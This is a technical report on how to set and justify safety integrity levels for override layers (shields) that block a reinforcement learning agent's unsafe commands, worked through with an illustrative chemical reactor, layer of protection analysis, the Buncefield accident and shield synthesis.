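# Safety integrity levels for components that block a learning agent's unsafe actions

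## Protection layers, safety integrity levels and reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If such an agent controls the heating and cooling of a chemical reactor, a separate component can check every command and block it or replace it with a safer one. An engineer must then state how far the plant can rely on that component. Process plants, railways and machine builders already do this with safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how dependable an automatic protective action must be, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Each level has a range of allowed failure probabilities and a set of required development methods.

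Researchers call the checking component a shield, a safety filter, a guard or runtime assurance, depending on its design. This report uses *override layer* for all of them. The reactor is an invented example with illustrative numbers. It runs at about 150 °C, and its reaction gives off heat. Above 200 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the coolant can remove it, which engineers call a runaway. The agent issues a command every ten seconds, and the override layer blocks any command that it calculates would take the temperature past 165 °C.

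### Equipment, demands and layers

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly in response to its inputs. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a 2005 introduction from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), illustrates the distinction with an electric motor. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is an example of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

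The *equipment under control* is whatever creates the hazard, which here is the vessel, its contents, the heater and the coolant line. A *safety function* is one specified protective action on that equipment. *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, gives an example similar to the reactor, in which a valve opens and lets water into the vessel when the temperature reaches a set value.

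A usable specification states what a safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. A hazard analysis determines the first and a risk assessment the second. In one example from IEC (2022), a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must reach SIL 2, reducing the risk by a factor of 150. Another IEC example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis might find that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within a second. The required reliability depends on whether the operator would lose a hand or only be bruised if the function failed, and on whether someone lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

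A *demand* is an occasion when a safety function has to act. For the override layer, a demand occurs whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action.

A *protection layer* is a safeguard that stands between the hazard and the harm. A process plant usually has several, and they come into play in this order:

1. The control system, which holds the process near its normal operating point. In the reactor this is the agent.
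2. An alarm and the operator who answers it, at 170 °C in the reactor.
3. An automatic shutdown with its own sensor and valves, which at 180 °C cuts the heating and opens the cooling fully.
4. A relief valve, which opens under excess pressure and needs no electronics.
5. Emergency response, such as evacuation and the fire crew.

Process Online's *How functional safety helps to save lives* compares the layers to rings around the plant and says that the more rings there are, the lower the SIL each one needs. Engineers divide the required risk reduction among the layers using layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of the event that starts the accident by the layers' probabilities of failure. This calculation is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that each can stop the accident regardless of what started it and whether the other layers work. If the override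 layer reads the same thermometer as the agent, one faulty thermometer defeats both, which is a *common cause failure*.

The list has no separate entry for the override layer. This layer sits between the control system and the equipment and checks commands before they take effect, whereas the shutdown at 180 °C acts only after the temperature has risen. Whether the override counts as an additional protection layer depends on the same test of independence.

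### IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

IEC 61508, the standard behind the SIL, grew out of concern about computers. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987. Brazendale (1995) traces the demand for a generic standard to the feedback on those guidelines. The ILO Encyclopaedia article, written while the standard was being drafted, lists the problems that the first computer-based systems revealed: inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software, and documents that did not match the installed equipment. IEC published the first edition in 1998 and 2000 and the second in 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* estimates that the third, whose draft scope adds a clarification on artificial intelligence, will follow early in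 2027. Several industries have their own versions of this generic standard. IEC 61511 is the version for refineries, chemical and pharmaceutical works and other process plants, and the United States adopted nearly the same text in 2004.

Both standards require a *safety life cycle*, a sequence of phases from first concept to decommissioning. IEC 61508 has sixteen phases: five of analysis, eight of realisation and three of operation. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the process version, in which engineers assess hazards and risks, allocate safety functions to protection layers, and write a requirements specification. They then design the system, install and validate it, operate and maintain it, modify it when necessary, and take it out of service. Verification and safety management continue throughout.

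The usual evidence for covering the whole life of a system is an HSE study of 34 incidents that involved control systems. IEC gives its breakdown by the phase in which the primary cause arose:

| Phase | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

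The sample is small, at thirty-four incidents, but nearly two thirds of the failures were in the system before it entered service, and redundant hardware would not have removed them. Another fifth came from changes made after that, and an agent that keeps learning in the plant keeps introducing such changes.

### The two SIL tables

IEC 61508 has one table for safety functions that face at most one demand a year and another for those that act more often or continuously. The first table uses the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average chance that the function does not work when a demand comes.

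| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is simply 1 divided by the PFD. IEC works through a case in which an unprotected process would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function with a factor of 80 stretches that to about 800 years; the accident is as bad as before, but rarer. A factor of 80 means a PFD of 0.0125, which is SIL 1. (A caption beside the same example puts the 80 in the SIL 2 band, which is a slip by the IEC's own table.)

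Above one demand a year, the measure is the *dangerous failure frequency* (PFH), the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

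The two tables agree at one demand a year, the dividing line between them. Each hourly band is the matching PFD band divided by ten thousand, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A function with a PFD of 0.1 and one demand a year misses one demand in ten years on average, or about 0.00001 per hour. The upper limit of SIL 1 is 0.1 in the PFD table and 0.00001 in the hourly table.

Away from that line, the choice of table matters a lot. If the reactor's agent proposes one unsafe command a day and the override function has a PFD of 0.005, the function meets SIL 2 in the first table. But on average it lets through nearly two unsafe commands a year, or about 0.0002 per hour, which is about twenty times the limit for even SIL 1 in the second table. Assigning a SIL to an override layer therefore requires knowing how often the agent will trigger it.

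The lowest failure figures in the two tables are also the lowest anyone may claim for a single safety-related system. The draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sets them at 0.00001 per demand or 0.000000001 per hour. The drafting committee considers these the limit of what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can currently achieve, though a simple design may do better.

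A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to actuator. In the reactor, the function includes the thermometer, the computer that runs the override layer, and the heater switch and coolant valve that carry out the substituted command. "This software is SIL 2" is therefore shorthand at best, and the draft third edition gives no final SIL to part of a function. A supplier can show that a component is good enough for functions up to a certain SIL, and the function's SIL can be no higher than the lowest such rating among its components. Failure probabilities also limit the function's SIL. Even if the override program has no faults, a valve that sticks one time in twenty limits the function to SIL 1 at most.

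### Random and systematic failure

*Random hardware failures* come from wear and other ordinary degradation. No one can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large population of similar valves fails at a steady rate. Engineers use such rates and the interval between tests to calculate the probability that a safety function is not working when it is needed.

*Systematic failures* come from mistakes in specification, design, installation, operation or maintenance. All software faults are of this kind, since programs do not wear out. Under the ILO Encyclopaedia's definition, if a particular set of circumstances causes such a failure once, it will do so every time those circumstances recur. For example, an override layer that uses the wrong formula for heat loss at low coolant flow fails whenever the flow is low and the formula matters, and never otherwise. Unlike a valve, it has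 no failure rate of its own, so any failure frequency assigned to it is really the frequency of those circumstances.

IEC describes systematic failure as the reason SILs exist. Designers in the 1970s attended mainly to random hardware failure, an approach that became inadequate as systems grew more complex. IEC concedes in the draft third edition that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead prescribes methods for avoiding and controlling mistakes, with more rigour at higher levels, and lets the engineer treat the target in the table as achieved once the function meets all the requirements. A SIL claim therefore rests on calculation only for the hardware. For the rest, the engineer shows that people followed methods supported by industry experience, and by convention this counts as meeting the target.

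This trade-off is reasonable for a shutdown system that has simple logic and rarely encounters difficult conditions. How well it works with a learning agent upstream depends on how the agent chooses its commands.

### How a learning agent comes to propose unsafe actions

In reinforcement learning an agent and its environment take turns. The *state* s is a description of the situation, for the reactor its temperature, its pressure, the coolant flow and how far the reaction has gone. The *action* a is what the agent does next, here a setting for the heater and the coolant valve. The environment answers with a new state and a *reward* r, a number whose rule the designer has chosen, for instance the value of the product made in those ten seconds minus the cost of the energy. The *policy*, written π(a|s), is the agent's rule of behaviour: it gives the probability of each action in each state.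 Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of the return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would never discover that its ratings were wrong. Training therefore includes *exploration*, in which the agent tries other actions to see what happens. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks an action at random with some small probability ε. This scheme does not distinguish dangerous actions from merely untried ones. The agent learns the difference from the reward, after it has acted, and *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) observes that a bad outcome can be as useful for learning as a good one. If ε is 0.01, about 86 of the 8,640 commands the reactor's agent issues each day are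 random. If one random command in twenty is unsafe, the override layer faces about four demands a day, or nearly 1,600 a year, far above the dividing line of one a year.

Engineers can avoid much of this by training the agent in a simulator and freezing the policy before it controls the plant. Freezing ends exploration, but the policy can still issue unsafe commands. One reason is that the simulator will differ somewhere from the real vessel. Another is that many reactions go faster when hotter, so the reward may rise with temperature up to the limit. If it does, a well-trained policy will hold the reactor close to that limit, where a small error is enough to cross it.

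Bragg and Habli argue that learning systems pose a problem for the traditional safety argument, which relies on predictions of how a system will behave and holds only while those predictions are correct. A learning program may change its decisions over time, and it is most likely to make wrong ones early in its operation. They also point out that a wrong decision need not cause harm, that a learner may find ways of lowering risk that no designer foresaw, and that too many constraints can make a system less safe. They further criticize the older methods for concentrating on hardware and tending to stop at deployment. This criticism fits some analysis techniques better than it fits IEC 61508, which has a whole part on software and three phases of operation.

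An override layer avoids this difficulty by applying the safety claim to a fixed component instead of the agent. Engineers can specify, test and rate that component in the ordinary way, even though the agent may change. But the rating still depends on the demands the component faces in use. The SIL method developed around controllers that fail rarely and by accident. When such a controller crashes or its output valve jams, the resulting demand is unrelated to the weak points of the shutdown system behind it.

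A learning agent may propose unsafe actions many times a day, and its training affects which ones it proposes. In the earlier example of the wrong heat-loss formula, an ordinary controller might produce the combination of low flow and high heating that exposes the fault once in ten years. But if commands in that region pass the override layer and yield slightly more product, training will make them more probable, without any intention on the agent's part, and the fault can then appear every week. Anyone who wants to assign a SIL to an override layer therefore needs to know which assumptions about failure rates the rating depends on, and which of them a learning controller violates.

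## Setting the required integrity level

The integrity level that an override layer needs depends on how bad the accident would be, how often something starts it, and what else could stop it. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) combines these in one multiplication. British regulators took a close interest in the method after an overfilled petrol tank exploded at the Buncefield depot in 2005. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) sets out the procedure.

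### From scenario to SIL

The analyst first defines the scenario, which is one hazardous event and its consequence. In the reactor, the temperature runs away, the vessel bursts and someone nearby dies. The analyst then lists every event that could start this. The Leadership Group recommends using a *demand tree*, with the hazardous event at the top. The analyst works down the tree by asking how each event could happen during start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The analyst leaves protective measures off the tree, which helps to reveal causes the plant has no protection against.

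The next step is to set the tolerable frequency. In the Leadership Group's matrix for a single scenario, an accident that kills one person is broadly acceptable below 1 in 100,000 per year, and one that kills two to ten people is broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per year. At higher frequencies, the operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The reactor example uses 1 in a million per year, and this figure must apply to that scenario alone. If a plant had ten such scenarios and assigned the whole site's allowance to each, the people on site would face ten times the intended risk.

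The third quantity is the frequency of the initiating event. Suppose for now that a conventional controller runs the reactor behind the override layer and fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, for example by commanding full heat.

The analyst then gives credit for anything else that could keep a runaway from causing a death. In the example, the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred, the operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, and someone is within reach of the blast half of the time. Occupancy is a *conditional modifier*, a circumstance that has to hold for the harm to occur, and not a protection layer, because nobody designed it to stop a runaway. The analyst multiplies by its probability in the same way.

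| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable frequency of the accident | 0.000001 per year |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 |
| Operator fails to deal with the alarm | 0.1 |
| Someone is in the danger zone | 0.5 |
| Product of these three probabilities | 0.0005 |
| Tolerable frequency of runaways that get past the override layer | 0.002 per year |

The last line is the tolerable frequency divided by the product. The tolerable frequency is one such runaway in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. The controller starts 0.1 a year, so the override layer may fail on at most 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02 of them. This is a risk reduction factor of 50, which is in the SIL 1 band. The specification should state the 0.02 as well as the SIL, because a function with a PFD of 0.08 is also SIL 1 but would allow runaways at four times the tolerable frequency.

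Small changes in the assumptions change the required PFD. If someone always works beside the vessel, it falls to 0.01, on the border of SIL 2. If the occupancy figure stays the same but the alarm gets no credit, it must be 0.002, well inside SIL 2. A full analysis would also add up all the initiating events, such as a loss of cooling water, because they all count toward the same 0.002 a year. The example leaves out the automatic shutdown at 180 °C to find what the override layer would have to achieve as the only automatic protection.

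### What a layer must show to earn credit

The multiplication is valid only if each layer deserves its factor. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, quote four tests from IEC 61511:

- *Specificity*: the layer exists to prevent or limit one hazardous event, whatever causes it. An override layer that predicts temperature earns credit against a runaway and none against a leak.
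- *Independence*: no common cause can disable it together with another layer that the analyst counts.
- *Dependability*: its designers have dealt with both random and systematic failures, so that people can count on it to do its job.
- *Auditability*: engineers can check regularly that it still works, for instance with a proof test.

The Process Safety Leadership Group also requires a layer to be complete, meaning that it can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time without help from any other layer. A high-level alarm with its own sensor is therefore only part of a layer. The layer also includes the operator who hears the alarm, the means of communication and the valve that the operator closes, and its failure probability must account for all of them.

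For an override layer, independence is the hardest of the four tests. In the simplest form of LOPA, a layer gets no separate credit if it shares a component with another layer or with the initiating event. The override layer acts through the same heater switch and coolant valve as the agent. If the valve jams shut, the layer cannot open it and gets no credit against that initiating event. It may get credit against an unsafe command sent to a working valve. A thermometer shared with the agent raises the same problem. A more detailed form of LOPA accepts "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to trace how each shared part can fail. The Leadership Group notes that sensors and final elements such as valves usually contribute most to a control system's failure rate, and these are the parts an override layer is most likely to share.

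Conditional modifiers must pass the same tests. If the operator answers the alarm by walking to the vessel, the occupancy factor of 0.5 is wrong, because someone will be there whenever the response comes too late. The example assumes the operator responds from a distant control room.

Under IEC 61511, an analyst also may not assume that the control system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour unless the company designs and operates the whole system to that standard. That rate is 0.0876 a year, or about one failure in eleven years. The limit holds even if the plant's own records show a lower rate. The Leadership Group explains that engineers may make minor changes to an ordinary control system without the change control and re-evaluation that a safety system gets. The limit applies to the system as a whole. Chambers and Pearson give the example of a sensor with 0.0000035 dangerous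 failures per hour, a logic unit with 0.0000015 and a valve with 0.000005. Each rate is below the limit, but they add up to exactly 0.00001.

The failure rate in the reactor example, 0.1 a year, is just above this limit. The limit also applies to an agent that replaces the controller, but it is only the lowest failure rate an analyst may claim, and an agent can fail far more often. Similarly, an ordinary control function that serves as a protection layer, or an automatic protection that does not comply with IEC 61511, can be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most ten. An override layer added as a module in the ordinary control software would therefore get a PFD of 0.1 at best, which could not fill the gap of 0.02, however well the layer did in tests.

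### Buncefield

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire had two nominally independent safeguards against overfilling a tank. The COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator for major accident hazards, investigated their failure for over four years and published its account in *Buncefield*.

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 was filling with petrol from a pipeline. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room and controlled three alarms. A separate high-level switch was supposed to close the inlet valves and sound a final alarm. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. All three alarms depended on its reading, so none sounded. The switch did not work either, and by 05:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after six. The explosion killed nobody but injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

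The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier never explained this, and the installer's staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. The periodic proof test, which should have supported the claim for this layer, instead disabled the switch, because afterwards the lever either stayed in the disabling position or could fall into it.

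The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year. Analysts of such tanks commonly assume 0.1 gauge failures a year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the earlier stoppages did not end in an overflow. Nobody could have obtained a realistic figure from the site's records, because supervisors did not always log the fault. They often freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and the operations manager was unaware of how often it stuck.

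According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other, and managers did not examine the two together. The supervisors had also come to use the alarms to control filling, and sometimes let the level rise past them. An alarm used this way becomes part of the control system and is no longer a backup to it. The same can happen to an override layer if an agent routinely drives the reactor up to the 165 °C limit and the layer is what keeps it there.

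### The reviews of operators' analyses

After Buncefield, operators of similar sites sent their layers of protection analysis (LOPA) studies to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, collected the figures from 15 of these studies and examined seven in detail. They worked only from the documents, so some of their criticisms may reflect poor reporting more than poor analysis.

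All the studies concerned the overfilling of fuel tanks, yet their total frequencies of initiating events ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year, a factor of 50,000. The site with the lowest total received 14 shipments of ethanol a year and the site with the highest received 192 deliveries of petrol, which explains a factor of 14. The remaining factor of more than 3,000 comes from the analysts' assumptions about errors and checks. At the ethanol site, the analyst split the arrival of a ship with too much fuel into steps and multiplied the 14 shipments by 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1, treating the checks as independent. This gave one such event in about 700,000 years. At the petrol site, the analyst used a formal method for human error and estimated that staff would miscalculate the free space in a tank nine times a year.

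Chambers and colleagues found that analysts had counted the same safeguards more than once. One company listed failures of the tank gauge and the operator watching the level as initiating events, then claimed credit for the gauge's alarm and the operator's response to it as a protection layer. Other analysts used low staffing to argue that nobody would be near the tank, and used it again to argue that anyone near the tank would probably survive. Many studies did not show that their protection layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often appeared in more than one layer.

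The most common fault was that analysts in all 15 studies took numbers from tables in the standard without enough justification. They usually assigned 0.1 to the gauge and 0.1 to the operator. No study described how the initiating events were identified, and only one tested how much the result depended on an assumption. Even so, 11 of the 15 recommended new overfill protection with a SIL, which Chambers and colleagues thought was a good position given the problems in the calculations.

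The Leadership Group wrote its guidance with these findings in mind, and HSE then asked for new studies. Chambers and Pearson found better supporting evidence in some of them, but also several of the old errors. In one study, two operators checked the level in a tank. The analyst gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a one in a million chance of a joint error. HSE's specialists consider 0.001 very low even for one operator, and people who work together at one site tend to make related mistakes. An engineer at another company could not say where its error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them. Chambers and Pearson also warn that a value found in two publications has often been copied from one to the other.

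These analyses covered equipment that had been in use for decades. Learning agents have no table of failure rates, so analysts have even more freedom in choosing the number.

### Ten unsafe actions a year

If the agent replaces the conventional controller and proposes ten unsafe actions a year, demands are too frequent for the PFD table. Dividing as before would give 0.002 / 10 = 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 band but is the wrong answer for the hardware.

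When demands come much more often than tests, the frequency of runaways due to hardware is the frequency of dangerous hardware failure, and more demands hardly change it. For example, if the override layer's hardware fails dangerously once in 500 years, or 0.002 times a year, and technicians test it every year, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average. The hardware is therefore out of action for 0.001 of the time. Multiplying by ten demands a year gives 0.01 unsafe commands let through per year, five times the failure rate. The product counts about five commands for each failure, but the first is enough to start a runaway.

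The right measure is therefore the dangerous failure frequency. The hardware may fail dangerously at most 0.002 times a year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. This limit assumes that each hardware failure leads to only one runaway because operators take the agent out of service after the first.

Working hardware can also let an unsafe command through if the program's limit, formula or temperature reading is wrong for the situation. The fraction of unsafe proposals that a working override layer lets through is its *miss probability*. With ten such proposals a year, it must not exceed 0.002 / 10 = 0.0002. This equals the PFD calculated above, but applies only to a layer in working order.

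Hardware failures and misses lead to the same accident, so they draw on one risk budget:

H + d × m ≤ 0.002 per year

Here H is the number of dangerous hardware failures a year, d the number of unsafe proposals a year and m the probability that the program misses one. If hardware failures take up the whole budget of 0.002 a year, the program may never miss an unsafe proposal. An even split allows 0.001 hardware failures a year, still within SIL 2, and a miss probability of 0.0001. Cutting the hardware's share from half to a tenth of the budget requires SIL 3 hardware, but raises the permitted miss probability only from 0.0001 to 0.00018.

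The demand rate has a far larger effect:

| Unsafe actions proposed | Highest miss probability, whole budget | Highest miss probability, half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten a year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One a day | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 365,000 |
| One an hour | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 8.8 million |
| Every command (one in ten seconds) | 1 in 1.6 billion | 1 in 3.2 billion |

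At one unsafe proposal an hour, the miss probability can be at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, about forty times smaller than the lowest PFD in the SIL 4 band. The hardware limit is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the same number, because a probability per demand numerically equals a frequency per hour when there is one demand an hour. They are still different quantities, since at ten proposals a year the hardware limit was also 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour but the permitted miss probability was nearly 900 times higher.

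A SIL 2 rating for the hardware therefore doesn't cover the misses, because the calculation behind the rating doesn't count a wrong formula running on perfect hardware. The development methods prescribed for SIL 2 don't establish the miss probability either, since they are the same whether the agent makes ten unsafe proposals a year or one an hour. An engineer who has followed them has good reason to expect few faults, but no evidence of whether the miss probability is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 4.4 million. That probability also depends on which unsafe actions the agent proposes, which can't be determined by inspecting the override layer alone. It needs to be estimated separately, from tests or analysis that reflect the agent's actual proposals.

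The calculation treats every missed command as the start of a runaway. This is pessimistic for an isolated miss, because the agent sends another command ten seconds later and the layer can block that one. It is less pessimistic when a wrong formula causes the miss, because the formula will probably give the same wrong answer for the next command.

A company that can't show a miss probability of 1 in 4.4 million can also rely on another layer, such as the automatic shutdown at 180 °C. If the shutdown has a PFD of 0.01 and is fast enough to stop whatever the override layer lets through, the budget rises a hundredfold to 0.2 a year. The hardware limit becomes 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too lax to need a SIL, and the permitted miss probability at one proposal an hour becomes 1 in 44,000. The shutdown would face at most 0.2 demands a year, so the rare-demand table suits it. This is likely to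 be easier for many plants than perfecting the override layer. The calculation no longer holds if the same bad command can also defeat the shutdown, for instance by heating the vessel faster than the shutdown's valves can respond.

### Where a demand rate can come from

The Process Safety Leadership Group describes three ways to obtain an initiating frequency. For equipment that breaks down, it is the failure rate. For a human task, it is the number of times a year that someone performs the task multiplied by the probability of error each time. For an ordinary control loop, it is at least the minimum in IEC 61511. An agent replaces a control loop, but the calculation for human tasks suits it better because it can make an error at each decision. The reactor's agent issues about 3.15 million commands a year, so ten unsafe commands a year correspond to an error probability of about 1 in 315,000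 per command. Published tables give probabilities of human error, though they are of uncertain value. For an agent's error probability, there are three other possible sources.

One method is simulation, in which engineers run the frozen policy in a model of the reactor and count the commands that the override layer blocks. At ten blocked commands a year, observing a hundred takes about ten simulated years, or 32 million commands, which a computer may get through quickly. Simulation gives a figure before the agent runs on the plant, and it can include rare disturbances such as a failing coolant pump. Its weakness is that the agent has probably learned in the same simulator and fits its errors. The Leadership Group similarly warns that manufacturers' reliability data may come from an idealised environment, and that reliability may be considerably worse in the field.

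Another source of data on demands is the plant's own log. The Leadership Group prefers data from the actual operation, and an override layer can record every command it blocks. If the layer blocks commands often, the log soon contains more data on demands than a conventional shutdown system produces in its lifetime. At low rates, though, the data accumulate slowly. Ten blocked commands in the first year are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about five to eighteen a year, even if the events are independent of each other. The log also omits unsafe commands that the layer failed to recognise, so engineers have to look for unexplained rises in temperature as well. The log does not yet exist when the SIL has to be set. Engineers can partly make up for this by letting the agent compute commands from live data while the old controller runs the plant, but those data cover only the situations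 that the old controller brings about.

Some of the errors in the fuel storage studies could easily recur with either source. An analyst might split an unsafe action into a request for high heat, a reactor already near its limit and a low coolant flow, and multiply the three probabilities. An agent that gains reward by running hot will request heat near the limit more often than by chance, so the product can be far too low. In a batch plant, an analyst might also account for idle time twice. If the reactor runs for 40% of the year and the log shows ten unsafe commands in that year, the ten already reflect the idle time and should not be multiplied by 0.4.

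The third candidate is to assume constant demand, with every command unsafe. This makes the hardware requirement almost no stricter, since the limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour does not depend on how often the agent errs. The figure also stays valid if the agent changes. For misses, the assumption gives the limit in the last row of the table, 1 in 1.6 billion, which no test campaign could confirm in a reasonable time. The assumption is useful for misses only if someone can prove that the override layer never misses within stated conditions, or if other layers provide most of the risk reduction.

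A reasonable compromise is to assume constant demand for the hardware and a stated maximum rate of unsafe proposals for the misses. The engineer might simulate the agent, find ten unsafe proposals a year and write a maximum of 100 a year into the safety requirements. If misses are allotted half of the budget, the miss probability must then be at most 1 in 100,000. The override layer counts its interventions, and operators return the reactor to the conventional controller if interventions occur faster than the maximum rate. The Leadership Group asks analysts to document their assumptions about how a plant operates so that others can check whether they still hold. It warns that factors such as the number of tank fillings in a year can change in ordinary operation without anyone noticing the effect on the analysis. An agent's rate of unsafe proposals can also change, with every round of training.

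## Designing a component that blocks unsafe actions

A maximum miss probability doesn't define which actions are unsafe or what the equipment should do instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that a layer that blocks unsafe actions is meant to limit the learned controller's authority, not to make that controller verifiable. The evidence for safety therefore has to come from the layer, starting with its specification.

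### What the specification must contain

Six things need to be in writing before anyone chooses a design. For the reactor, with illustrative values, they are:

- *Unsafe states*: any temperature above 180 °C, where the automatic shutdown acts.
- *Replacement action*: heater off, coolant valve fully open.
- *Safe state*: a condition in which the equipment can stay indefinitely. Here it is a vessel at or below 150 °C with the heater off and coolant flowing. For a robot arm it is a standstill.
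- *Response time*: the layer decides once a minute whether the agent may heat, and cooling takes effect five minutes after the valve opens.
- *Sensors*: a thermometer that the agent does not use, accurate to within 1.5 °C.
- *Behaviour on failure*: the heater runs only while the layer renews a permission signal every minute. If the signal stops, a relay cuts the heater and a spring opens the coolant valve.

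The agent still sends a command every ten seconds, but the layer's decision on heating holds for a minute. The permission signal protects against a computer that crashes or loses power, but not against a program that keeps running with a wrong formula and renews the permission every time.

The replacement action needs its own hazard analysis. In some reactions, for example, cooling lets unreacted material build up, which can then react all at once when the vessel warms again. The specification must also cover states in which no safe action remains, for instance after an unforeseen disturbance. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) suggest taking a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the least dangerous action available. If the model offers no safe action from the start, they say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement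 where possible. An engineer with a SIL target would have to revisit the risk assessment before doing that.

### Why heating stops at 166.5 °C

The rule for the reactor follows from the specification and the fact that the temperature never rises by more than 2 °C a minute, whatever the heater and the reaction are doing. Suppose the thermometer shows r and the layer allows another minute of heating. The true temperature may already be r + 1.5, and a minute later it may be r + 3.5. If the layer then blocks heating and opens the coolant valve, the reaction can keep warming the vessel at the full rate for five minutes before the cooling takes effect. The temperature could then peak at r + 13.5, which must not exceed 180 °C.

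| Step | °C |
|---|---|
| Limit | 180 |
| Thermometer may read low | −1.5 |
| Rise during the minute of heating just permitted | −2 |
| Rise before the cooling takes effect (5 minutes at 2 °C) | −10 |
| Highest reading at which the layer may permit heating | 166.5 |

The layer must therefore block heating when the temperature reading is above 166.5 °C. The earlier examples used 165 °C, which is rounder and slightly stricter. The same margin covers a crash of the override computer, because the heater stays on for at most a minute after the last permission.

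The table also shows how to give the agent more room to act by raising the threshold. A perfect thermometer would raise it by 1.5 °C, and deciding every ten seconds instead of every minute would raise it to about 168.2 °C. Shortening the cooling delay by one minute would raise it by 2 °C, more than either of those changes, so the best investment may be a faster coolant system rather than a cleverer program.

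Control engineers call this kind of margin *constraint tightening*. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) cites a reinforcement learning algorithm that tunes such margins itself and keeps the process within its limits with high probability. A fixed margin is easier to defend to an assessor, but its reliability depends on the figures used to calculate it. If the temperature can in fact rise by 3 °C a minute, a threshold of 166.5 °C is too high.

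### A shield computed in advance

For one temperature and one heater, an engineer can work backwards from the limit by hand. With more variables a computer has to do it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave an algorithm that computes all permitted actions before the agent starts:

1. The engineer writes the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It has operators such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step", so the reactor's rule is G(temperature ≤ 180). A program converts the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states that keeps track of whether the rule still holds.
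2. The engineer writes an *abstraction* of the environment, a coarse model with finitely many states. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that could happen after each action.
3. The program combines the two into a game. In each round the environment makes a move, which can be the worst one possible, and the controller answers with an action.
4. The program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the *winning region*.
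5. The shield permits an action only if every possible result lies in the winning region.

In the reactor, the program would first mark all temperatures above 180 °C. It would then mark every state in which the cooling is off and the true temperature is above 170 °C, because the temperature may rise another 10 °C even if the cooling starts at once. A minute of heating from 168 °C can reach 170 °C, so heating must stop at a true temperature of 168 °C, or a reading of 166.5 °C.

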